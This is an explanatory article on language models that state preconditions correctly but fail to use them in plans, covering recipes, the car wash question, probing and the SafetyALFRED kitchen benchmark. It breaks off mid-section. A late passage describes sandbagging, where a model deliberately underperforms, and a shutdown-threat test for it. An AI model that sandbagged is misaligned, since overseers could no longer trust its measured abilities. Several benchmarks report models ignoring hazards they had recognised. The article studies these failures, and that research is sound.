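# Knowledge that language models hold but do not use when they plan, and prompts that draw it out

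## Plans, preconditions and effects, and the observation about GPT-4

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People ask these models for plans, from recipes and travel routes to lists of commands for a robot. A plan is only useful if whoever follows it can carry out each step when its turn comes. When someone asks a model directly what a step requires or changes, the answer is often right, but the same model can still write a plan that doesn't take this into account. Researchers call this mismatch the knowing-doing gap (some papers write "know-act gap"). One way they have tried to close it is to change the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model to respond to.

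### A pot of pasta

The terms for describing plans come from automated planning, a field of artificial intelligence decades older than language models. An *action* is something an agent can do, such as filling a pot. Its *preconditions* are what must be true before the agent can do it, and its *effects* are what the action makes true or false. The *world state* is the set of facts true at a given moment. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is *valid* if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end.

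Suppose the goal is cooked, drained pasta. At the start, an empty pot is on the counter, the burner is off, and the pasta is dry in its packet. A six-step plan is enough to reach the goal.

| Step | Preconditions | World state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the pot with water | Pot is empty | Cold water in pot; pot on counter; burner off; dry pasta in packet |
| 2. Put the pot on the burner | Pot is on the counter | Cold water in pot; pot on burner; burner off; dry pasta in packet |
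| 3. Turn on the burner and wait for the boil | Water in pot; pot on burner; burner off | Boiling water in pot; pot on burner; burner on; dry pasta in packet |
| 4. Tip in the pasta | Water is boiling; pasta in packet | Boiling water and raw pasta in pot; pot on burner; burner on |
| 5. Wait ten minutes | Pasta in boiling water | Boiling water and cooked pasta in pot; pot on burner; burner on |
| 6. Turn off the burner and drain the pot | Cooked pasta in pot | Cooked, drained pasta in colander; pot empty; burner off |

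Without step 3, the other five steps still read smoothly, and none is wrong on its own. But the water is still cold after step 2, and adding the pasta requires boiling water, so the plan fails at that point. After the ten-minute wait, the pasta is still raw. A reader finds the fault only by tracking the state from step to step and comparing it with what the next action requires.

The same check has a compact mathematical form. Treat a state *s* as a set of facts. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set of facts it deletes, del(*a*). The agent can take *a* in *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the new state is

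*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Starting from *s*₀, a plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ produces the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The plan is valid if pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* and all the goal facts are in *s*ₙ. The shortened recipe fails the first condition because "the water is boiling" is a precondition of tipping in the pasta but is missing from the state before that action. Any fact that an action neither adds nor deletes stays the same, so the pasta is still in its packet after someone fills the pot.

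Planning researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation that dates from 1998. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts. A domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. A task file then names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Step 4 of the recipe might look like this in a domain file:

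```
(:action tip-in-pasta
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (boiling water) (in pasta packet))
  :effect (and (in pasta pot) (not (in pasta packet))))
```

Once a problem is in this form, a program called a validator can check a plan for it without human judgement. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses each action, checks the action's preconditions against the current state, and confirms at the end that the goal holds. But a validator checks only the preconditions listed in the domain file, so if boiling water were missing from the list, the recipe without step 3 would pass. A recipe in ordinary English has no domain file, so somebody has to judge whether its steps fit together.

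### What Xie and colleagues noticed

The remark about GPT-4 from which this subject starts was a by-product of other work. In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a world model, a system that can tell whether an action is possible in a given state and what the state will be afterwards. To train it, they needed a large collection of everyday actions, each with its preconditions and effects. They were interested in domains, such as cooking, with a lot of *action chaining*, where the effects of some actions supply the preconditions of others. In the pasta recipe, each step from step 3 on needs something that an earlier step brought about. A step such as "lay the table" would not be part of this chain.

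They knew of no such collection, so they had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, write one. In preliminary prompting experiments, they found that GPT-4 had the knowledge about preconditions and effects but "does not necessarily apply that knowledge when generating plan action sequences". Xie and colleagues gave no example, but in the pasta case GPT-4 might correctly answer that the water has to boil first and still write a recipe in which nobody turns on the burner. They concluded that drawing the knowledge out would take careful prompting, and devised a five-step procedure to do it. Some of its prompts contain few-shot examples, which are a few solved cases placed before the real one.

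This is thin evidence. It is a plausible impression from people who had spent a long time prompting the model, but Xie and colleagues did not report how many prompts they tried, how many of the plans had faults, or whether GPT-4 correctly stated the preconditions that its plans then broke. The figures in their paper concern the collection they built and the models they trained on it. "Not necessarily" is also a weak claim, because it is true of a model that makes a mistake in one plan out of fifty and of one that makes mistakes in most of them. They also gave no measurement for the first half of the observation, that GPT-4 and two rival models of the time were reliable when asked what an action requires.

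GPT-4 is also an old model now, and planning is one of the areas where its successors have improved most. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new PDDL tasks in eight domains, many of them far larger than those in earlier tests, and checked every answer with a validator. GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4, solved none, and GPT-4.1, a later relative of GPT-4, solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, the best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

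Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to its training for problems that require reasoning. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Users of older models had to ask for one, typically by telling the model to think step by step. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that prompting for a chain of thought improves results on multi-step tasks. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked.

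These scores do not settle the issue Xie and colleagues raised, because a PDDL task states every precondition. The model has to keep track of the preconditions but does not have to recall them. Strong models now do this well even when the names are meaningless. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks after Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings. When GPT-4 wrote recipes for Xie and colleagues, it had to recall the preconditions itself. In February 2026, models differed widely on a one-line question that also required this.

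### Walk or drive

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a 15 February post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kévin. He had told four chatbots (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The post spread quickly, and a thread about it on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

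This is about the smallest planning problem possible, with one step and a choice between two actions. The effect of walking is that the person is at the car wash, while driving puts both the person and the car there. Washing the car requires the car to be there, so only driving leads to the goal. Neither this condition nor the car's location is stated in the question; people assume the car is at home. An unstated condition that determines which action is right is called a *hidden constraint*. Jo links the case to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969: a reasoning system must work out what an action leaves unchanged, and it has no principled way to tell which unstated facts matter.

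Four chatbots answering once each are weak evidence. Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He works with Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single gateway. He sent each of the 53 models the original wording with no further instructions, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right on some runs, and 33 were never right.

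GPT-5 was among the 15, with seven correct answers out of ten. The same model solved 205 of the PDDL tasks, one of them with a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

The reasoning fields are more informative than the totals. Most of the wrong answers gave the same reason, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 observed that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it still chose "walk", ignoring the relevant fact it had just stated. Some right answers also rested on poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single run because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument on all ten repeat runs but chose "walk" each time.

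As a comparison group for Wunderlich, the firm Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said "drive". That is a better rate than 46 of the 53 models achieved over ten runs, but lower than Wunderlich had expected. Presumably most of the others knew that the car has to be at the car wash but, like the models, failed to apply this precondition, because they only had to press one of two buttons and had no reason to think for long.

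How much a model deliberates seems to matter, but it does not explain every result. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that, according to IBM scientist Chris Hay, the failures typically come from smaller models or from ones with "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results partly fit this: the reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice in ten, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time.

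The exact question has lost most of its value as a test because, as Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, pointed out, models have since picked up the answer from the web. But models still make the same type of error. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, on new scenarios with the same structure. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

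Wunderlich's conclusion that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never answered correctly is too strong for at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo ran a 100-metre version of the question on that model. With no added instructions, it recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that this follow-up question was leading, since it nearly states the condition the model had missed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found something similar across a much larger set of trick questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Models that had gone along with an impossible task could often supply the missing common sense once they were no longer doing the task.

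## What it means to hold knowledge and not use it

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected its car wash answer, it may have already known that the car had to be there, or Jo's leading question may have supplied that fact. *Latent knowledge* is knowledge that someone can show a model has, whether or not the model's output reflects it. A claim that a model has a knowing-doing gap therefore needs evidence both that the model holds the fact and that its plan does not use it.

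### Asking, hinting and probing

The simplest way to test whether a model holds a fact is to ask it directly. If a model says that the water must be boiling before the pasta goes in, that is decent evidence that it holds the fact. But the wording of the question can give the answer away. "Does a car have to be at the car wash to be washed there?" names the condition, so the model only has to confirm it, whereas a planner has to think of the condition without help. "What has to be true before a car can be washed?" gives away less because the model has to name the condition itself.

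If the knowledge question comes before the plan in the same conversation, the model can read its own answer while it plans. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) avoids this by putting the knowledge question and the action question in separate prompts that are identical up to the final line.

A model that gives a wrong answer may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that supplied the original surrounding text. They counted it as *known* only if the model could answer all four questions about it, which varied the phrasing and the direction. (A model might say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band first played at that club.)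 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33% of them. Anyone who measures a knowing-doing gap has to choose between these standards. Under the looser *encoded* standard, more facts count as known, so more bad plans count as failures to use knowledge.

Another test is to give the model a hint and see whether it then gets the answer right. In the classic experiment of this type, Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*) gave students a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays have no effect on the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Only about one in ten students found this solution unaided.

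In one of the experiments, 27 students first memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test. In one story, a general could not send his whole army down any single road to a fortress because the roads were mined, so he split it into small groups that converged on the fortress along different roads. Gick and Holyoak then told 12 of the students that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them solved the medical puzzle. Only three of the 15 students who were not told about a hint solved it. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 parts.

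The experiment was small but well designed. The recall test showed that the students without the hint had the story in memory. The hint gave no information about which story was relevant or how it applied, so it could only have helped people who already had the knowledge. In a follow-up with only the relevant story, 43% of students found the solution before the hint and 76% had found it by the end. Pedone (2001) summarises this line of work with similar figures. About 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% solve it with a story, and roughly another 50% solve it once they hear the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also replicated the benefit of the hint.

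Hints to language models seldom show so clearly that the model already had the knowledge, because many of them state the missing fact, which would also help a model that never had it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models made mistakes when choosing between two scientists, even when they had correctly answered a separate question about each one. Giving them both scientists' full profiles removed nearly all the errors. The correct answers to the separate questions are persuasive evidence that the models had the facts but failed to use them, which the improvement from the profiles alone would not show.

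A hint may also work only because it makes the prompt longer or breaks up its usual wording. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, controlled for this on hidden-constraint questions like the car wash one. They compared a prompt that stated the constraint with one that had a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. Stating the constraint raised Llama-4's accuracy by 29 points more than the neutral sentence did. For Gemini 3 Pro the difference was only 2 points, so a comparison without the neutral sentence could have overstated the hint's effect.

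The remaining test does not depend on what the model writes. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and a *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to give a precise definition of hidden knowledge. Take a question *q*, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. Let *S* be any method that uses the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of *q* according to *S* is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

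*K*(*q*; *S*) = (number of pairs with *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) / (number of pairs).

The full definition averages this over all phrasings of the question. An *external* method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an *internal* one may also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

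One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability that the model Gemma 2 would write them ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and scoring it by the probability of "True", ranked the correct answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

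The probe found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best external method across about 1,700 questions and three small open models. The figure was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The 40% may overstate hidden knowledge, because the definition requires a comparison with every possible external method and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. They also used only one phrasing of each question.

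Probing a model requires access to its activations, which most outsiders don't have for models such as GPT-5. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In one of the two models that Li, Krishnan and Padman probed, a probe could read the constraint with 88% accuracy, but the answer barely changed when they swapped in activations from a prompt that stated the constraint.

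These tests can disagree about the same model. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but it became worse at saying what it was avoiding. If tested only with direct questions, the model would seem not to know a rule that it nearly always follows.

### What counts as using a fact

A plan uses a fact if it is consistent with the fact and would have been different had the fact been different. A model can write "bring the water to the boil" because almost every pasta recipe contains those words, without using the fact that pasta needs hot water to soften. One test is to tell the model that this pasta softens in cold water. A model that was using the fact will now leave the burner off, while one that was repeating a familiar recipe will probably still turn it on.

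Likewise, a model that always says "drive" gets the original car wash question right, but it also tells someone to drive 50 metres to the car wash to buy a gift voucher. This type of error is common. When Li, Krishnan and Padman removed the hidden constraint from their questions, seven of the 14 models they tested lost more than ten points of accuracy because they kept choosing the answer the constraint would have required. A model's *selectivity* is the difference between how often it acts on a constraint when the constraint applies and how often it does so when the constraint doesn't apply.

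### Counting the facts that go unused

Suppose a researcher has 100 planning problems that each depend on one fact. For each problem, the model answers a direct question about the fact and, in a separate conversation, writes a plan. It answers 90 questions correctly and writes 60 plans that are consistent with the fact, and it does both for 55 problems.

| | Plan respects the fact | Plan violates the fact | Total |
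|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered correctly | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Question answered wrongly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The most direct measure of the knowing-doing gap is a conditional probability:

P(plan violates the fact | model answers the question correctly) = 35/90 ≈ 39%.

A simpler calculation subtracts one accuracy from the other (90% − 60% = 30 points). This is easy to work out from published results, but it can understate how often the model ignores a fact it knows. The 35 cases in which the model did so are partly offset by the five in which it got the question wrong and the plan right (35 − 5 = 30). With other numbers, the offset can hide the gap completely. If a model answers 60 questions correctly and writes 60 good plans, the difference is zero, even if only 30 cases are in both groups and half of the facts it knows go unused.

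If a paper gives only the two accuracies, a reader can still work out limits on the conditional rate. With accuracies of 90 and 60 out of 100, between 50 and 60 items must be correct on both measures, so the conditional rate is between 33% and 44%. If both accuracies are 60, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 67%.

Subtracting one figure from the other is even worse when they are on different scales. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a 53-point gap between a small model's knowledge and its behavior on descriptions of medical cases. The knowledge figure, 98.2%, is the chance that a probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The behavior figure, 45.1%, is the share of hazards that the model's written answers detected. Both figures are useful, but the difference between them is not a percentage of cases or hazards.

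Some recent work uses the conditional form. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, a model reads a history of a source's reports and judges whether the source is honest. When the Qwen models correctly said that the source reported the opposite of every result, they still took its word about a new pair of options more than 80% of the time.

*PaperGuide* (2026) applies the measure to a choice among three options whose values the model has to calculate first. The trained model, PaperGuide-7B, calculated correctly on 16.5% of steps and both calculated and chose correctly on 8.3%, so about half of its correct calculations went unused. For the comparison model, Qwen 2.5-7B, the figures were 13.7% and 5.7%, so 58% went unused. The paper describes this as a reduction in the knowing-doing gap. But the two models calculated correctly and then chose wrongly on nearly the same share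 of all steps, 8.2% for PaperGuide-7B and 8.0% for Qwen. PaperGuide-7B had a lower rate of unused calculations because it calculated correctly more often and the additional correct calculations mostly led to correct choices, so it helps to report the counts along with the rate.

Lucky guesses inflate the conditional measure. If a model knows 80 facts and guesses on the other 20 yes-or-no questions, it will get about 90 right, and a bad plan that follows a lucky guess will look like unused knowledge. Asking each question several times and in several ways reduces the problem. The measure also misses plans that respect a fact by accident, so some of the 55 good plans in the example may not have used the fact either. In the bottom row of the example, the model violated five of the ten facts it got wrong, which is not much worse than the 39% for facts it got right. If that pattern held in a larger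 sample, it would mean that knowing a fact makes little difference to the plans.

### Other causes of the same bad plan

A model can answer a question correctly and still write a bad plan for reasons other than a knowing-doing gap, and it can also seem to know something it does not. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, points out that the output is the same whether the model left something out or was unable to provide it. Telling the two apart requires a further test on the model itself.

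When a plan contains a mistake, the easiest cause to check is ignorance. For example, a model's plan might put an aluminium pan on an induction hob, which heats only magnetic metal. A tester can ask the model in several phrasings which pans work on such a hob. If it keeps answering that any pan will do, it lacks the fact, so no prompt can draw it out.

Misperception is different, because the model knows the rule but is wrong about the situation. It may know that pasta needs boiling water but have lost track of whether the burner is on. To test for this, a researcher can stop at the step that fails and ask the model what is true at that moment. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked a model such questions as it navigated a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked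 and still chose to move that way, so it had not misread the grid.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure the two causes separately. They split the value lost by a move into a part due to uncertainty about the state and a part due to choosing a worse move than the model's own beliefs supported. The second part fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. The method is promising, but the numbers are rough because they depend on an estimate of what the model values. Before the model reasoned, that estimate predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

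A model may also misread the task. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* checks for this by printing the answer in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B still got only 62% of one type of question right, so the paper leaves that model's other results aside.

A model may know every rule in a long planning problem, track the state well and still fail to find a sequence of actions that works, which is a failure of search. A researcher can test for this by shortening the problem to a single decision that still depends on the fact in question. If the model then chooses correctly, the length was probably the difficulty. The car wash question already involves only one decision, so GPT-5's occasional wrong answers to it are hard to attribute to search.

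It is harder to rule out that a model has a different goal. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to deal with first in scenes such as one where a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water and an e-book reader falls in beside it. The dog is fine, but the water is damaging the e-book reader. Four human raters always chose the object in the benchmark's main scenes, while models often chose the dog. On eight scenes selected because models chose the person or animal especially often, Qwen3.5-27B stated the risks correctly every time but still chose the person or animal in 58% of the conversations.

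By the conditional measure this is a large gap. But the models may be following a rule that living beings come before property, in which case they have taken the risk to the object into account and given it less weight. Two results support this explanation. When the experimenters replaced the animal with a sturdy object such as a rubber ball, models generally saved the fragile one. Adding the rule about living beings to a model's reasoning moved its choices by 19 to 38 points, while reminders of the facts moved them by about 5 points at most. The experimenters do not claim that saving the object is morally right. A good test is to state the goal in the request, for example "keep the total damage as low as possible". If the choice changes, the model had a different goal before.

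Asking the model to defend its choice can help as well. In *DistressBench*, models compared their own reply with one that included what they had left out. When they had left out practical help, such as where to turn, the models explicitly argued in 39% of their explanations that leaving it out was right. Such explanations may be rationalisations, but one would not expect them from a simple oversight.

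Finally, a model may withhold what it knows on purpose. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One way to check for this is to give the model the same planning task twice, once unchanged and once with a note saying that any model that plans well will be shut down. If the errors appear only with the note, the model can use the knowledge and is choosing not to. Withholding can also be harmless, as when a model breaks a rule it knows because a teacher asked for a recipe with one deliberate mistake for pupils to find.

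### Is a recited rule knowledge?

All of this assumes that a correct answer shows knowledge. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that for language models it often does not. They reason that an exam can test understanding of a whole subject with questions on a tiny part of it, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognise one.

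The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of examples such that any human whose interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. This may not hold for a model, because a model may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. A model that labels every example in the keystone correctly but whose *f* differs from *f*\* has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of the Potemkin story.

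"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, for example, and then wrote lines that did not fit it. The classifying rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, which means 0.55 corresponds to about 28% wrong answers. In raw terms, the models did better at classifying than at the other two tasks.

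If this is right, the 90 correct answers in the worked example may include many recitations, and part of the 39% measures shallow knowledge rather than unused knowledge. Mancoridis and colleagues tried requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that models which passed did only modestly better on further questions. But their standard here was ten more correct answers, and a model that gets 90% of questions right would manage ten in a row only about 35% of the time. They also used examples, without a human comparison group, to argue that people who understand the concepts would not make these mistakes. All seven models are now well over a year old.

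Their claim that the models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept fits some models better than others. They had each model produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.04, though it failed the three tasks about as often as GPT-4o did. Its ideas of the concepts seem to have been consistent but sometimes wrong.

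The best reply to the objection is that knowledge comes in degrees and no single test settles how much of it there is. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, list several signs of understanding, each of which they consider fallible: explaining the principle, predicting new cases, solving hard ones, answering "what if" questions, and making errors that follow a pattern. On this view, a model that can define a sonnet but not write one has part of what we mean by understanding a sonnet. Gekhman and colleagues' *K* expresses the same idea as a number between 0 and 1. Queloz and Beckmann add that the signs work together "at least for human agents", so their view is compatible with Mancoridis and colleagues' worry that a good explanation is weaker evidence when it comes from a model.

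Failure on a task is also imperfect evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because the task may require a separate skill. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example. When asked for the probabilities of a set of outcomes, models came within 0.03 of the right distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. When asked for one random outcome at a time, over 200 separate requests, they were off by 0.43 to 0.52, whatever the prompt. Since they described the distribution correctly, it would be odd to say that they did not know it.

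The objection is also weaker for preconditions than for sonnets. To write a good recipe, a model needs to notice that the water is still cold after step 2, but it does not need a general grasp of boiling. A tester can therefore ask about the case as well as the rule: "The pot has just gone onto the burner, which is off. Can the pasta go in now?" A model that answers correctly has applied the rule to the situation in which its plan goes wrong, which is much more than reciting it.

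## What models know when asked and what their plans do

An experimenter can measure how often a model fails to use something it knows by presenting the same situation twice, once as a question and once as a task. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulated kitchens with eleven models that can read images and text. Two other benchmarks from 2026 check plans for hidden mistakes but do not ask the models about those mistakes separately, so they are weaker evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge.

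### The same kitchen as a question and as a task

The kitchens come from ALFRED, an older collection of household chores for simulated robots, such as washing a knife or heating a potato. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues added six kinds of hazard to the scenes. A scene might have a spoon in the microwave, a phone in the sink, a burner left on, a fridge or a cabinet left open, or the object the robot needs lying on a dirty floor.

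Each model played two roles in separate conversations. As a safety judge, it received the robot's goal, the robot's actions so far and the current scene, and had to say whether there was a hazard and what it was. As the robot, it received the same information and had to choose the next action. The robot's instructions required it to deal with any hazard before continuing with the chore, and they included a solved example with a different type of hazard. A model that continued with the chore despite a hazard was breaking an explicit instruction, so a difference in goals is unlikely to explain the low scores.

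In one scene, a phone is in the sink and the chore involves running the tap. The model identified the phone as a hazard when acting as the judge, but when acting as the robot, it wrote that there were no hazards and turned on the tap.

At every step, the model saw the correct history of actions, whatever it had chosen earlier, so its own earlier mistakes could not make it miss a hazard. The experimenters also ran every test both with the image alone and with an added text description of the objects and their states. From images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 52.5% of hazards and dealt with 33.1%. With the description, it recognised 92.5% and dealt with 60.1%. The description raised both scores but left a large gap between them, which largely rules out poor vision as the explanation for the gap. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the open-weight model with the best recognition score, recognised 60.8% with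 the description and dealt with 12.3%.

The averages hide large differences between hazards. These are the figures with the text description, in per cent:

| Hazard | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recognised | Gemini 2.5 Pro: dealt with | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B: recognised | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B: dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner left on | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.2 |
| Unsafe object in microwave | 100.0 | 92.9 | 63.8 | 0.0 |
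| Fridge left open | 100.0 | 91.7 | 31.7 | 7.9 |
| Water-sensitive object in sink | 85.7 | 35.7 | 55.3 | 0.0 |
| Needed object on dirty floor | 92.9 | 28.6 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| Cabinet left open | 76.5 | 11.8 | 14.1 | 7.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap between recognising a hazard and dealing with it for three hazards, and a very large gap for the other three. Its figures are rough because the experimenters ran it on only 100 examples to save money. The percentages for open cabinets fit a sample of 17 scenes in which the model recognised the hazard 13 times and dealt with it twice. The Qwen figures are more reliable because they come from the full set.

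Qwen 2.5 VL 72B recognised most of the unsafe objects in microwaves but never removed one. When models failed on this hazard, 55% of their wrong actions were to close the microwave or turn it on, as the chore required. Models chose actions more reliably when there was no hazard. For example, Qwen 3 VL 32B picked the expected action 81% of the time when it had to handle an object and no hazard was present, but it dealt with only 20% of hazards.

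#### How many recognised hazards did the models ignore?

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues report an *alignment rate*, the share of scenes in which a model succeeded in both roles or failed in both. This is a poor measure of whether a model uses its knowledge, because a model that recognises nothing and fixes nothing would score 100%. Gemma 3 4B dealt with only 1.5% of hazards but had a higher alignment rate (71.0%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.2%). This partly explains their finding that larger models tend to be less aligned, since small models recognise fewer hazards and so have fewer chances to ignore one.

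The alignment rate is still useful, because together with the other two figures it gives the conditional measure from the previous section. Let *Q* be the share of hazards a model recognised, *E* the share it dealt with and *A* its alignment rate. The two roles disagree in 1 − *A* of the scenes. Some of these are hazards the model recognised but did not deal with, and the rest are hazards it dealt with but had not recognised. The first group is larger than the second by *Q* − *E*, so

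recognised but not dealt with = (*Q* − *E* + 1 − *A*) / 2.

For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B this is (60.8 − 12.3 + 100 − 49.6) / 2 ≈ 49.5% of hazards. Dividing by the 60.8% it recognised shows that it ignored about 81% of the hazards it had identified as a judge. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Recognised (%) | Dealt with (%) | Alignment rate (%) | Share of recognised hazards not dealt with |
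|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 36% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2 | 19.7 | 55.6 | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8 | 12.3 | 49.6 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 | 7.0 | 64.2 | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8 | 1.5 | 71.0 | 96% |

On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the five and Gemma 3 4B the worst, which is the reverse of their order by alignment rate. (All the averages give each type of hazard equal weight.)

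These numbers probably overstate the knowing-doing gap, partly because the two prompts differed in more than the role they gave the model. The judge's prompt was a few sentences long, while the robot's was a long page of actions, subgoals and rules. When the experimenters gave the judge a similarly long prompt, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B recognised only 44.4% of hazards. About a third of its 48.5-point gap therefore seems to come from the longer prompt rather than the change of role. Qwen 3 VL 32B recognised 57% with either prompt, so this objection does not apply to it.

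The judges also raised many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87% of the moments when the experimenters had not introduced one, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B did so in 64%. The recognition scores still have some value, because a "yes" earned credit only if an automatic check found that the answer named the right hazard. But a robot that acted on every alarm could not finish its chores.

Finally, the judge had to name the hazard but not the remedy. A model may know that an object on a dirty floor is unhygienic without knowing which of the robot's seven actions would solve the problem. To score, the robot had to choose the one action that counted and also label its purpose as removing a hazard. Asking the judge "What should the robot do next?" would have matched the robot's task more closely.

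#### Splitting the work between two agents

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then paired two copies of each of the nine open-weight models. One copy wrote a report judging the scene, and they added it to the prompt of the other copy, which acted as the robot. Unlike most hints, the report could not add knowledge that the model lacked, because it came from the same model.

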